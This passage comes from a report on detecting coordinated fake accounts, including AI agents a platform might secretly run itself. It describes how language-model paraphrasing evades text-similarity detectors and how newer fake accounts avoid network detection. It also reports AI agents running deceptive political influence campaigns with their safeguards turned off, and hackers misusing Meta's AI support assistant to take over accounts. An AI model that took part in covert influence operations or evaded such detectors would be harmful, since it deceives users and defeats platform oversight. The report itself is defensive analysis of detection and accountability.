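| Identical text | All channels post the same text | 1.00 | Each channel posts its own paraphrase | 0.36–0.53 |
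| Links | Posts carry the same link | 1.00 | Posts carry no link | About chance |
| Timing | Channels post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts are spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording | Paraphrases with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims without such names | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

Comparison by meaning uses a model to turn each post into a list of numbers, with similar lists for posts that have similar meanings, and then compares the lists using the same cosine similarity as before. It worked on paraphrases, and even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. Using language models to reword posts is therefore much more effective at evading comparison by words than comparison by meaning.

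But the last score in the table makes the detector look more reliable than it was. When each channel posted its claim only once a day, the ten channels ranked most suspicious included, on average, at most one campaign channel. Real channels that relayed the same news agencies resembled each other more than the fake ones did. In the hardest case, catching 80% of the campaign meant wrongly flagging about 17% of the real channels, or roughly 30 real channels for every eight campaign channels caught. The detector wrongly flagged 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones. Some of these groups were small, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but a platform that used such a detector without human review could easily punish one political side.

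Antonakaki and Ioannidis also tried the same detectors in a simulation where a language model wrote the posts for most of the ordinary channels too, and all of them failed. These channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones, so the campaign no longer stood out. Some simulated channels also repeated the campaign's claim in their own words, and the detectors misclassified some of them as members. The test probably exaggerates the problem because a single model wrote the posts for all the simulated channels. Still, finding a campaign by comparing texts should become harder as genuine users write more with AI.

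Language models can leave detectable patterns in their text. A simple classifier based on short letter sequences could usually tell the simulated posts from real ones, with a score of 0.96. However, it had been trained on examples from the same model, Qwen2.5-72B, and an operator can switch models or edit the output. It would also do little against a campaign on a service where many honest people use the same model.

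### What a small budget still buys

Laboratory tests don't show how well platforms perform in practice, so the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence regularly buys fake engagement and counts how much of it stays online. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts describe the round that ran from September to November 2025. The team registered 28 accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts and ordered likes, comments, shares, views and followers from commercial sellers. Just over 30,000 fake accounts delivered more than 100,000 pieces of engagement.

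The stated price of the main test was €252, but the same figure appears elsewhere for a separate test with adverts. The listed costs of that second test, €130 and €121, total €251, so the price of the main test is uncertain. It was certainly low, since the team's ten cryptocurrency payments totalled about $230.

| Platform | Fake engagement still live after four weeks, 2024 | The same, 2025 | Fake accounts removed after five weeks, 2025 |
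|---|---|---|---|
| X | 62% | 43% | 82% |
| YouTube | 79% | 56% | 55% |
| VKontakte | 99% | 70% | 96% |
| TikTok | Almost 100% | 68% or 83% | 4% |
| Facebook | 93% | 79% | 39% |
| Instagram | 99% | 84% | 22% |
| Bluesky | Not tested | 100% | 55% |

(TikTok has two figures because the report's table and its text disagree.)

The platforms removed half of the fake accounts on average, up from about 13% in 2024, although this average gives Bluesky the same weight as Facebook. Most platforms still left most of the fake engagement in place. Bluesky removed more than half of the accounts but none of the likes and follows that the team had bought, and on VKontakte the engagement remained after the bots that had delivered it were gone.

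Five days after Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported a sample of the accounts, no platform had removed more than a quarter of them, and X had removed 2.5%. TikTok removed the fake activity from posts the team showed it, but left similar activity on posts the team had not disclosed. This suggests that TikTok could recognise the activity once someone pointed it out, but that its routine checks were missing it.

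The team also tried to register accounts automatically. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the accounts immediately, while TikTok and YouTube let the software through without a CAPTCHA, the puzzle meant to tell people from machines. X and Instagram showed one, but the team could pass it to a paid solving service. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame had earlier published a harmless bot post on all eight platforms they tried. Meta's platforms were the hardest, but the researchers succeeded there on the fourth attempt, after three suspensions.

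The NATO experiment has an important limitation, because the team could see which likes were still visible but not whether a platform had stopped counting them when it ranked posts. It also tested cheap bots that anyone can hire. A platform that misses these bots is unlikely to catch people who try hard to hide, but one that removes them all might still miss a careful operation.

### The agent campaigns of 2026

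In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used AI agents to run influence campaigns with very little human involvement. According to US officials and security researchers quoted in the story, which The Indian Express also carried, the operators used freely available Chinese models, mostly with the safeguards turned off. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false political posts. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a longer version of the story, adds that the agents handled every stage, including coordinating messages, and that the campaigns were crude. Investigators concluded that the Chinese and Iranian campaigns were state-backed and traced the two Israeli ones to private companies.

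The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, shared memes critical of the Republican Party and attracted nearly 80,000 followers. They were almost certainly the network that Meta had announced three weeks earlier, which had 4 Facebook accounts, 31 Instagram accounts and about 79,400 followers. Meta, however, mentioned AI only as the source of some of the content, and Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) found the tactics not especially novel. The claim that agents ran the whole campaign therefore depends on anonymous officials. They may know more than Meta published, but a few people could also manage 35 accounts by hand.

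IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company, is the named operator of one of the Israeli campaigns. It confirmed that it had given agents control of social media accounts but said this was defensive research into how AI models could be misused. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said that it had bought 10,000 accounts, that only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents' comments were not very successful, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). The other 9,000 may have failed because the platforms caught them or because they were already faulty when sold. A US official instead said that the agents had created thousands of accounts themselves, which posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before the Israeli election.

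Meta removed 1,044 Instagram accounts and 215 Facebook accounts that it traced to a firm-for-hire operation in Israel, without naming the firm. Automated accounts used AI to write relevant comments under posts by the network's main accounts, to make those accounts look popular. The operators called this method "Mother-Child". Network analysis can detect such comments because they all appear under the same few accounts, even when they share no wording and a text comparison finds nothing.

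Other operators have started to avoid that pattern too. In an analysis included in the report by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, the detection company Cyabra finds that newer fake accounts interact less with each other and more with real people. They comment under posts by journalists and influencers who already have an audience. Cyabra sells tools against such accounts, so it has some interest in making them sound formidable, but the Iranian network also tagged journalists and politicians. If fake accounts rarely interact with each other, the dense cluster that a coordination network depends on becomes much harder to see.

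Meta nevertheless maintains that behavioural detection still works against operations that use AI, because they leave behavioural, technical and network signals that are difficult to hide completely. Its evidence comes only from the networks it caught, since it can't count those it missed. An internal investigation found the Iranian accounts even though they connected only through US and Canadian IP addresses, but they already had 79,400 followers by then.

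## What happens when that detection is pointed at the platform's own accounts?

Most of these methods would still work on platform-run accounts, as long as the accounts' activity goes through the same checks as everyone else's. The missing evidence would mostly be about how an account was created, because an engineer can add one directly to the company's database without a phone number, email address or device. But an investigator with access to the company's records can look up who runs an account, which outsiders can only infer.

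| Signal | What happens to it when the platform runs the account | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone, device, login and IP history | May be blank, or point to the company's own servers | Insiders, for whom the gap is a clue |
| Checks at registration | Never happen if software creates the account directly | Nobody |
| Friends, groups and other surroundings | Survive once the account deals with real members | Mainly insiders |
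| Shared targets and timing | Survive if the actions enter the usual logs, though software can spread them out at little cost | Both |
| Wording and meaning | Survive, but innocent users increasingly resemble one another too | Both |
| Tips from other companies | Mostly disappear if the platform uses its own model on its own machines | Staff and users remain as sources |
| Operator | Becomes a lookup in the company's records | Insiders; outsiders must infer it |

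A classifier trained on outsiders' accounts has little evidence to use when the phone, device and login fields are empty. Depending on how its engineers handle missing values, it may treat the blanks as suspicious or as average. An insider can instead list the accounts that post every week but have never logged in. People can't normally post without logging in, so the list should be short and consist mostly of automated accounts. The company could fill the fields with invented devices and logins, but somebody would have to write code to do that, and the code would be good evidence of intent to deceive.

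Network and timing signals depend less on how the account began. The 200 agents in the invented gardening groups would all post from the company's data centres, and four of them would repeatedly appear in the same threads. SynchroTrap should link such agents quickly through their shared IP addresses and targets, unless the company has set its integrity system to skip the company's own traffic. Comparing accounts also helps when each one looks normal, as in the botnet of 1,140 accounts that *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) examines. The botnet used ChatGPT to write its posts, and its accounts posted and interacted in very similar ways.

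### Looking up the operator

*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) notes that researchers have had good results finding coordinated accounts but only limited success telling which of them are inauthentic. Whether a platform-run account is inauthentic depends largely on who controls it.

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents that Meta later bought, shows how much easier detecting coordinated accounts is with access to a platform's records. In early 2026, the security firm Wiz found that anyone could access its database. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, and the database showed that about 17,000 human accounts operated them, an average of 88 each.

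Without the database, researchers had to work from the posts. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate agents that ran on their own from those a person was steering. The usual agent software runs on a schedule, so Li measured how regularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their average. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give 0.18, and gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours give 1.16. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

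Only 9,838 of about 56,000 agents had posted often enough to measure, and 30% of those fell between the two thresholds. Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent had to authenticate again. But the paper is inconsistent about whether human-operated or scheduled agents returned first, which weakens the check.

Timing was more convincing evidence for four accounts that wrote 32% of the comments in Li's initial data. When more than one of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Their comments were also more varied than those of other agents, so a search for similar text would have missed them. Li also found that 39% of all comments had no author's name. Li suggests that either the platform's own automation wrote them or somebody was hiding their source, which Moltbook's engineers could probably have checked with a single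 query.

*Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for Moltbook agents that secretly shared an operator. The signs it used were identical posts, activity in the same ten-minute windows, numbered names and replies to an agent's own posts. It found at least one of these signs in 3,734 of 27,270 agents (13.7%). The leaked ratio suggests that far more of the registered agents shared an operator, although this may not have been true of the active ones.

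Even an unusually complete public record leaves gaps. In mid-2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating wrote thousands of pages on a public German wiki. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) draws on the archived edits and the wiki's request log, but it can only estimate the number of test runs, which OpenAI presumably knows exactly. The estimates range from about 800 to 1,400, depending on the method.

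### Why rare accounts swamp a good detector

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 500 are undisclosed accounts run by the platform itself. A detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so it flags 400 undisclosed accounts and 9,995 innocent ones. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are undisclosed accounts, is 400 / (400 + 9,995), or about 4%.

The same detector would do well against ordinary abuse. If 5% of the accounts were abusive, as Facebook's engineers once estimated on their service, it would catch 40,000 of them and wrongly flag 9,500 others, a precision of 81%. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) makes this point about child sexual abuse offenders, whose accounts are probably orders of magnitude rarer than abusive accounts in general. The ranking scores that researchers often publish don't reflect this drop in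 precision, because they stay the same however rare the target is. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites work from 2015 that showed this.

The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. The table keeps the 500 hidden accounts and the 80% detection rate, but uses the false-alarm rates of two systems from the previous section.

| Source of the false-alarm rate | Rate | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
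|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1% | 9,995 | 4% |
| Antonakaki and Ioannidis, frequent campaign posts | At most 0.3% | About 3,000 | 12% |
| The same study, hardest quiet campaign | 16.6% | About 166,000 | 0.2% |
| SynchroTrap at Facebook | About 0.003% | About 33 | 92% |

SynchroTrap's false-positive rate is a rough estimate, calculated by dividing its wrong catches in a month, at most about 20,000, by Facebook's 600 million daily users. Nobody knows whether it caught 80% of its targets. The last row still shows that detection can work when the targets are rare, if they act so closely in step that almost no other accounts resemble them by accident. A network that posts twice a week in varied words is much harder to detect.

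Tools that judge accounts one at a time often have false-positive rates well above 1%. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta et al., 2026) tested several, including a language model asked to spot bots. The results imply that the language model caught 62% of the bots in one standard collection of Twitter accounts and wrongly flagged about 27% of the humans, although a specialised detector did better. Botometer, once a popular public tool for scoring Twitter accounts, classed 47% of members of Congress as bots until May 2019, when the figure suddenly fell to 0.4%, according to *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022).

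Instead of running the detector, an insider can query the account-creation records. The query lists every account that the company's software created or controls and removes those the company has publicly labelled, which leaves the 500. It takes seconds, and its accuracy does not depend on how rare such accounts are. However, it misses accounts if the records are incomplete. If a team opened 30 of the accounts on ordinary phones through the public sign-up page, the query would return 470. The detector should catch about 24 of the missing 30, which makes it a useful check on the query.

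The platform can also use its creation records to rule out false alarms. A program can check all 10,395 flagged accounts against those records without any innocent user losing an account or hearing of the inquiry. An outsider who published the same list would be wrong about 25 of every 26 accounts.

Outsiders could try requiring two detectors to agree. If the second were as good as the first and their errors were independent, both would flag 320 hidden accounts and only about 100 innocent ones, raising precision to 76%. But errors are rarely independent. A detector that compares wording and one that compares meaning may both flag a person who writes with an AI tool.

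### Alike without communicating

Copies of one language model can behave alike without communicating, because copies given the same prompt sample their answers from the same probability distribution. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and compared the answers by meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82.

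Some of this similarity comes from answering the same question. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt also had a similarity score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded that score two or three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller than the headline figure suggests.

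They also objected that Jiang and colleagues had collected no human answers for comparison. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, with 23 models and 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between different models and 0.657 between different people. The gap between one model and different people remained when they compared short sequences of letters instead of meanings, so it isn't just a quirk of the software that measures meaning. But an operator can reduce the similarity just by changing the prompt, as Schaeffer and colleagues did.

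Models also tend to make the same choices. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues had more than 20 models play games in which players try to pick the same option without communicating. Their coordination index is the probability that two randomly chosen players match. If eight of ten agents pick one topic out of five and the other two both pick a second topic, the index is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9) = 0.64, compared with 0.2 for random choices. The models often did as well as people or better, though they struggled when the obvious answer depended on culture. Models from the same family matched more often because their answers varied less.

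If 60 of the gardening agents ask about slugs on the same wet Monday, a coordination network may well link them, even if they had no information about one another. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that models are worse than people at staying different from one another when a game rewards it. Agents instructed to seem unrelated might therefore still make similar choices, which would help an investigator.

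Ordinary users now write with the same kinds of models, which makes the investigator's job harder. In 2023 the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description, releasing it in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used Australia as the comparison. They estimate that AI wrote more than half of the petitions by people with access to the tool, and that access raised the average similarity between petitions by 0.056, or 23%.

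The new average similarity was still about 0.3, far below the 0.85 at which Antonakaki and Ioannidis counted two posts as matching, so it doesn't show how many petitioners a detector would flag. But detectors look for unusually similar pairs, and the roughly 3,800 petitions in a typical week of the study make about seven million possible pairs. Even a small increase in the share of very similar pairs could cause many people to be flagged.

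Text comparison would work worst if a platform's hidden agents used the same model as the writing tool it offers its users. The comparison could put the agents in one cluster with thousands of honest users. The platform could exclude those users from the cluster by checking who had used the tool, but an outside researcher could not make that check.

### Experiments with groups of agents

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) examines how much direction agents need before they act as a network. The study simulated a social network of 50 agents. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag, and the other 40 were ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign. In one set-up, the campaign agents had only the goal. In another, they also had a list of their teammates. In a third, they proposed strategies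 every five rounds and received a ranked summary to follow. Each set-up ran three times, for 50 rounds each time.

| Measure | Goal only | List of teammates | Joint strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | Not applicable |
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what agents re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

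Giving agents a list of their teammates had nearly as much effect as joint planning. The goal-only column is more striking, because only nine of the other 49 agents were teammates, so an agent that re-shared at random would choose one about 18% of the time. The goal-only agents had no list, but at the start only campaign agents had the hashtag, so it showed which posts came from teammates.

The experiment probably makes detection look easier than it is. The ordinary agents had varied profiles based on real Twitter users, while the ten campaign agents shared a task, which alone would make their posts more alike. Agents given a broad goal, such as raising engagement, also have no hashtag by which to recognise each other.

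Shared memory may be a more realistic route to coordination for a platform's own agents. Abrahamsson (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave each of four agents a short arithmetic task and a storage space that the prompt described as its own, though all four used the same space. Two of the agents held complementary halves of one calculation. No prompt mentioned other agents. Coordination depended on whether a model saved its intermediate result and later looked at the storage again. Adding or removing the sentence "check your workspace again before submitting" switched that second look on or off. Abrahamsson recommends separating and logging any storage that agents share.

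A shared feed can have a similar effect. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) reports that agents' wording converges when they see and vote on one another's posts. On the German wiki, any agent could see the latest edits, and *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) attributes the agents' behaviour there to copying. An investigator who finds no messages between a platform's agents therefore can't conclude that they acted independently.

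### Planting a network to find

A company that reports finding no hidden accounts of its own should be able to show that its detector would have found them. It can test this by having one team plant several small networks, using the same server-side route that a product team would use, while an outside party keeps the list. A second team then runs the detector without knowing how many networks there are, if any. The second team must not see the creation records during the trial, and the planted accounts must not carry the usual marker for test accounts, because the detector could identify them by that marker alone.

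Some networks should be harder to detect than others. One might copy text, another might use varied personas, and a third might have only a broad mandate and a shared memory. The trial also needs innocent groups that are easy to mistake for networks, such as a gardening club whose members all use the platform's writing tool. Otherwise a detector could score well by flagging everyone who writes with AI.

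The precision of an estimated detection rate depends more on the number of networks tested than on the number of accounts. If a detector finds 80 of 100 unrelated accounts, its true detection rate probably lies between 71% and 87%. But accounts in one network tend to be caught or missed together, so 100 accounts in 20 networks give little more information than 20 separate trials. If the detector finds 16 of the 20 networks, the plausible range is 58% to 92%.

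Planting accounts on the live service to test for deception deceives real users. The NATO centre, whose 2025 round was its sixth since 2019, limits the harm by buying engagement for its own non-political posts. Testers can also insert invented accounts into a copy of old data, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did, so that no user sees them.

Simulation makes much larger trials possible. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 agents, along with matched runs without the campaign. They recorded who did what and who saw it, so a tester would know what a detector had missed. However, simulated users can be far too alike, and neither a simulation nor a copy of old data would show whether the live integrity system examines the platform's own accounts. Checking that requires running at least a few harmless accounts on the real service.

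The inquiry also needs a threshold for how suspicious an account must look before the detector flags it. Researchers who study outsiders usually set a high threshold to avoid flagging ordinary users. An internal inquiry can use a lower one, because ruling out a false alarm takes only a lookup. But the company has an incentive to set a high threshold so that it can report finding nothing. It could also set one so low that the 400 real cases are lost among thousands of false ones that nobody checks.

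An outside party should therefore set the threshold before the trial, and the company should publish how many planted networks and innocent accounts the detector would have flagged at that threshold and at others. *Prevalence Determines Precision* gives an example of setting a threshold in advance. Before analysing price data, the researchers registered that they would claim a fast effect only if their measure reached 0.30. It came out at 0.068, so they made no claim.

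## Why do integrity systems exempt the platform's own accounts and traffic?

Platforms exempt their own accounts and traffic mostly because detectors built to catch outsiders would otherwise keep interrupting legitimate work. A help account sends thousands of nearly identical replies, test accounts post and delete all day, and internal software acts at machine speed from a few servers. All of this matches the patterns spam filters use to detect botnets. Engineers therefore keep exemption lists of accounts and traffic that the integrity system skips or treats more leniently. These lists could also help a hidden network of platform-run accounts avoid detection, even if nobody wrote them for that purpose.

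There is little public evidence of how large platforms treat their own accounts. The clearest case is still Ashley Madison, whose code excluded the company's bots from its spam sweeps. The best-documented exemption lists, at Twitter and Meta, protected outsiders such as the US military and celebrities, but they show how exemptions arise and why they tend to remain after the reasons for them are gone.

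### How an account becomes exempt

The simplest reason to exempt an account is that the system flags it by mistake. Meta says its spam classifier wrongly flags some reputable publishers because they post so often. A platform's official accounts would have the same problem, and suspending one by mistake is embarrassing, so someone adds it to an exemption list.

Internal services can bypass the checks without being on an allowlist. When a member posts from a phone or browser, the platform checks the login and limits how many requests the member can make. Internal software can directly call the code that creates a post. It has no password to check, and a rate limit meant for one person would stop a service that sends notices to millions. The exemption is hard to find later because no one had to request or approve it.

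Training data can also create an exemption. Suppose a company trains a classifier on its past enforcement decisions, and the data include 2,010 accounts with no device history. Ten are abusive. The other 2,000 are the company's own, which it labelled benign because it had never acted against them. The classifier would associate a missing device history with an abuse rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the 5% that Facebook's engineers once estimated for their whole service. It would then treat a missing history as a sign that an account is safer, even if a product team had created the account last week to pose as a gardener.

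Finally, the rules are written for users. A moderator who receives a complaint about one of the company's own accounts may have no rule to apply or penalty to impose, and will probably close the case or pass it to the team that runs the account.

### Facebook's simulated users

Test accounts need an exemption because they often break the rules on purpose. *WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes WW, a Facebook system in which bots with test accounts simulate a community on the company's real infrastructure. Some bots play scammers and receive a reward for finding suitable victims, while simpler bots play the victims. Engineers vary what the scammer bots can see and do, looking for changes that would hinder scammers without getting in the way of normal users. Other bots try to access each other's private photos to expose faults in the privacy rules.

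These bots call Facebook's internal product libraries directly instead of sending web requests or using the app's screens. But when one bot sends another a message or friend request, the action goes through the same back-end code as a real member's.

Facebook kept the bots away from real people in several ways. Privacy settings limited whom they could reach, and a layer of software between the bots and the platform controlled what they could do and observe. Read-only bots were allowed near real data because they could not change anything. For bots that could write, Facebook's strategy included building large artificial social networks where they would meet only each other. Facebook also excluded the bots' activity from its production metrics, which required the platform to distinguish them from real users.

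The paper shows that by 2020 Facebook could run software that behaved like a community of users and was separated from the real community largely by settings. Nothing in it suggests that a WW bot ever contacted a member of the public. The marking that protects the metrics helps an investigation by letting the company list its bots, but hinders it by removing them from the charts where an analyst might have noticed something odd.

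### The 52 accounts at Twitter

On 26 July 2017 an official working with US Central Command (CENTCOM), the military command responsible for the Middle East, emailed Twitter a spreadsheet of 52 Arabic-language accounts and asked it to "whitelist" them. Several had stopped appearing under hashtags, and the official guessed that Twitter had flagged them as bots.

Twitter's site integrity staff applied an exemption tag that same day, according to internal logs described in Fang's *How Twitter Aided the Pentagon's Covert Online Propaganda Campaign*. An engineer told Fang that the tag in effect gave the accounts the privileges of verified ones without the visible blue tick. Those privileges included protection from the software that flags spam and abuse. The original flags may well have been false alarms. A former employee said that Twitter had expanded its detection of Islamic State activity,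 and that the military's accounts triggered it because they often engaged with extremists.

CENTCOM had told Twitter that all the accounts would be openly attributed to the US government. Several later deleted the attribution and posed as ordinary users. One, @mktashif, replaced its picture with one that outside researchers identified as a deepfake, and described itself as dedicated to serving Iraqis and Arabs.

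In May 2020, a Twitter vice-president sent a Pentagon lawyer a list of military accounts, including some that Twitter had discovered itself and thought might break its rules. An executive circulated the original list again in January 2022. Twitter suspended many of the accounts in May 2022, but the listed accounts that remained still had their exemption tags when Fang examined the records.

Over three days, a Twitter lawyer ran the searches Fang requested, so Fang may not have seen every relevant document. Techdirt's *Finally! An Interesting Twitter Files That Appears To Reveal Sketchy Government Behavior* accepts that the story revealed real misconduct by the government but objects to the claim that Twitter aided a covert campaign. The accounts were labelled when Twitter exempted them. In Techdirt's view, Twitter failed by having no rule to remove the exemption tag, or at least call in a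 human reviewer, when an account changed its name or description. Techdirt also complains that nobody with access to Twitter's records asked how long the exemption list was, who could add to it, or whether anyone reviewed it.

That explanation is fair for 2017 but less convincing for the later years, because by 2020 senior people at Twitter were discussing these accounts as a possible problem and the exemption was still in place. The emails don't show whether they kept it deliberately or had forgotten it existed.

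### Cross-check and technical corrections

Meta's programme, cross-check, was much larger, with about six million users according to Techdirt. Meta built it to avoid removing posts by mistake, as it explained in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021). It asked for that guidance after documents from former employee Frances Haugen had made the programme public. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, answered in December 2022.

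The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* accepts that mistaken enforcement is a real problem at Meta's scale. Meta was attempting about 100 million enforcement actions a day, so even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day. But the Board concluded that the programme mainly served business interests. It also learned that Meta had a separate, stronger kind of exemption, which the company called a "technical correction".

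| Mechanism | What qualifies | What happens to a flagged post |
|---|---|---|
| Early Response Secondary Review | Any post by an account on Meta's lists | It stays up until specialised staff have reviewed it |
| General Secondary Review | Posts by anyone that an algorithm ranks as needing a second look | It stays up for two to four days, then Meta applies the original decision if nobody has reviewed it |
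| Technical correction | A listed account, for one type of violation | The software blocks the enforcement action |

Early Response Secondary Review delays enforcement by more than five days on average, and one post waited 222 days for a decision. A technical correction prevents enforcement altogether for the type of violation it covers. Meta applied about 1,000 of these corrections a day, or one for every 100,000 enforcement attempts. Meta said it used them mainly for impersonation and for spam or inauthentic behaviour, which are the violations a network of fake accounts would be most likely to commit.

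Meta also admitted that its earlier exemptions had combined unintentionally. Different teams could each grant the same account a different exemption, and together these protected some accounts from many kinds of enforcement. Each team could have acted reasonably, and someone reviewing any single exemption would have missed the combined effect. In cross-check itself, one employee could add an account to a list without anyone else reviewing the decision.

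The Board had trouble examining all this. Meta fully answered 58 of the Board's 74 questions. It refused to hand over the list of protected accounts, citing users' privacy, and after almost five months supplied a version without names. The Board learned little about a quarter of the Instagram accounts on the list beyond the fact that they existed.

Meta now audits most of the cross-check lists every year, and a small part of the politics list every three years, according to a response it last updated in October 2024. Several teams, including Legal and Policy, review new technical corrections. Meta promised to publish a yearly count of the accounts that benefit from these corrections, to search for unintended exemptions and to report what it finds. It refused to mark protected accounts publicly, arguing that this would make them targets. It also declined to require a second employee's approval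 for each addition to a list, because of the staff time this would take. None of the six categories of protected account that Meta described to the Board is specifically for the company's own accounts, so these changes may not cover them.

Exemptions can also attract people who want to misuse them. In 2025 a Reuters reporter placed test ads on Facebook and Instagram through resellers linked to Meta's partner agencies. In theory, a person had to review a partner's flagged ad before Meta removed it, while Meta's software often shut down other advertisers' flagged ads at once. Reuters found that more than 75% of harmful ad spending came from accounts with partner protections, according to Fortune (2025). It is hard to know how much of this the protections caused without knowing the partners' share of ordinary ad spending.

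### When X suspended Grok

An official account can still be suspended. On 11 August 2025, X suspended @grok, its own chatbot's account. The account was back within minutes, briefly without its verification badge (Amin, 2025, *Why Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Grok Was Suspended On X*). Elon Musk, who controls X, called the suspension "just a dumb error".

Grok gave at least three contradictory explanations for its suspension from X, according to Gizmodo. One was that it had accused Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. Musk said Grok didn't know the reason, which is probably true. X's press office did not immediately answer The Hill, and RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025) noted two days later that there had been no official explanation.

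Outsiders can't tell whether a person or a program suspended X's chatbot account, or under which rule. The suspension does show that X's enforcement could reach one of the company's own accounts, and that the company could reverse it almost immediately. Millions of people can notice when a famous chatbot disappears. But if a detector caught a hidden network of the platform's own accounts, staff could restore it just as quickly and nobody outside would know. The correct detection might then lead staff to exempt those accounts to prevent another suspension, much as Twitter exempted accounts when CENTCOM complained.

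### Meta's support assistant

Trusting internal software too much can do harm even when the company has no hidden accounts. Meta had promoted an AI support assistant as a faster way to recover locked accounts. From about 17 April to 31 May 2026, hackers took over other people's Instagram accounts by asking the assistant to send password resets to email addresses they controlled.

Meta told the attorney general of Maine that the assistant had "functioned as intended", but that a bug in a separate piece of code meant the system didn't check whether the address belonged to the account (Whittaker, 2026, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*). Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reports that the hackers also used software to disguise their location, so that they seemed to be in the same area as the account's owner.

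Meta notified 20,225 people. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* reports that Meta considers this an upper bound because some of the requests may have come from the real owners. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* cites a *New York Times* figure of about 34,000 affected users, roughly 20,000 of whom had their accounts compromised. Some of the hijacked accounts published posts their owners had not written.

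Meta's distinction between the assistant and the code around it is useful for fixing the bug. It also shows how the trust between them failed, because each part could handle a request as if another had already checked it. A request that reached the reset system from Meta's own software could have started with any stranger typing into a chat window.

The attack should have been easy to spot. Each fraudulent reset involved a link going to an address with no previous connection to the account, which the rules were supposed to make impossible. If all 20,225 resets were fraudulent, they averaged about 460 a day for 44 days, so a daily count of such links would have risen from zero before the attack to hundreds during it. But a company is unlikely to keep that count if it trusts its own software never to send such links.

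Meta disabled the assistant, removed the faulty code and began checking similar tools. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) mentions an earlier report, from March that year, that an in-house AI agent at Meta had exposed sensitive user data to unauthorised people.

### Owners and expiry dates

Every exemption could have a named employee responsible for it and an expiry date. If nobody renews it, the integrity system treats the account normally again. If the employee changes jobs, the exemption should end unless someone else takes it over.

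If the CENTCOM exemptions had been limited to one year, they would have lapsed in July 2018, and someone at Twitter would have had to review the accounts before renewing them. By then, any account that had dropped its government label would have been easy to notice. But an expiry date wouldn't catch an account that changes in its second month until the year is up, so Techdirt's proposal is also necessary. A change of name, picture, description or operator should suspend the exemption until somebody has checked the change. A new prompt or goal for an AI agent should do the same, since it can change the account's behaviour completely without changing the profile.

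Exceptions can undo much of the benefit of expiry dates. In 2022 Meta's cross-check tags generally expired after a year, but those for "civic and government" accounts had no default expiry date. CENTCOM's accounts would probably have been in that category. Renewal can also become a formality, especially if it is done by the product manager whose targets depend on the accounts. Someone from another team should have to agree, even though Meta considers a second approval too expensive for cross-check. A platform has far fewer accounts of its own than the six million in cross-check, so the cost should be much smaller.

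### Scoring without acting

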